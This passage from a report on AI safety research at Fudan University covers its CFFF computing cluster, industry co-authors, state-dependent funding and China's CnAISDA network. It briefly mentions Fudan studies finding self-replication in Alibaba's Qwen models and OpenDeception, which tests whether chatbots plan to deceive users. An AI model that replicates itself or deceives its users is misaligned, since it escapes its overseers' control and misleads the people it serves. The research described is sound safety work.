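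CFFF consists of a high-performance cluster on the Fudan campus and an AI cluster in an Alibaba data centre 1,500 kilometres away in Ulanqab. According to the news site Huanqiu, a project can use more than a thousand processors at once, and the platform can train models with 100 billion parameters, about six times the size of MOSS.

This removed the most obvious limit on what Fudan could train, but it might not have saved the MOSS website, since CFFF's partners designed it for research, not public use. Its priorities are also scientific. The partners planned models for the life sciences, materials and integrated circuits, and the first published result was a weather model with 4.5 billion parameters. Huanqiu reported that the platform had over 5,200 users and more than 550 projects by Fudan's 120th anniversary in 2025, so a safety group has to compete with many others for computing time.

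Yin and Zeng report that students in Qian's AI security course, newly open to undergraduates, run their programming experiments on CFFF. Evidence that the platform changed the safety research is harder to find. In the years after its launch, the language group still did most of its training on models of about 7 billion parameters. That may reflect a shortage of processors, but small models are also quicker to train repeatedly, which helps when comparing methods.

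### Companies as co-authors and test subjects

Company researchers have worked on many of Fudan's papers. ByteDance staff contributed to the PPO report, Hikvision staff to its sequel and Ant Group staff to the GenPTW watermark. The embodied-AI institute had four joint laboratories with companies, including Baosight Software, when it opened, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Fudan University unveils embodied AI institute* (2025).

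A company that supplies staff or computers could discourage unwelcome findings about its products. Alibaba is the best test of this at Fudan, because it helped to build CFFF and signed a strategic agreement with the university in 2023. Since then, Fudan's groups have published unflattering findings about memorised test problems and self-replication in Alibaba's Qwen models. These don't rule out pressure in other cases, since suppressed findings would not be published.

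### What this money favours

In October 2026 ChinaTalk argued that the main obstacle to AI safety research in China is a lack of material resources, and that independent groups have "basically no money". Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, most of which went to health and education, compared with $557 billion in the United States. A 2016 law puts charity work under the Communist Party's leadership. Another law from the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved partner.

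Safety research therefore depends largely on the state and mostly takes place in institutions with a broader mission. ChinaTalk has raised the concern that young researchers have few places to pursue a strange idea before officials decide it matters. Such a system probably favours work that a ministry, a city or a company already wants.

In January 2026 Fudan's president, Jin Li, told a meeting on research that science at the university had to move from the "small logic" of developing disciplines to the "large logic" of serving national needs (Fudan University, 2026). Much of Fudan's record fits this aim. Shanghai paid for Qian's work on AI-generated content, the security lab writes test questions for the national standard, and the newest institutes are mostly for robotics. The university's main technical launch at the 2025 World AI Conference was a platform with over 200 models and tools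 for scientists (City News Service, 2025).

The self-replication papers are only a partial exception, because the government had already listed replication as a risk. OpenDeception is a better counterexample, because Yang's group studied whether a chatbot plans to deceive its user even though none of the topics in Shanghai's call covered that question. Tests like these are fairly cheap, so a professor whose laboratory already has money for ordinary computer security can probably add them without a dedicated grant.

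A university post can therefore make up for some of the missing independent funding, at least for researchers senior enough to choose their own subjects. It is less help to graduates who want to work on AI risk full-time. Fudan's publications also don't show which projects its researchers considered but dropped for lack of funding.

### China's AI safety network

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, started in February 2025. ChinaTalk describes it as a network of people already employed at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a ministry think tank and other institutions. It is unclear whether Fudan takes part.

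Membership of CnAISDA would probably make little difference to Fudan's laboratories. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government, and that it didn't appear set up to test frontier models itself. It began without a budget or staff of its own, so it had no obvious means of paying for Fudan's experiments. Fudan can make contacts abroad through its own governance centre, and two senior UN officials visited the university the day after the centre opened.
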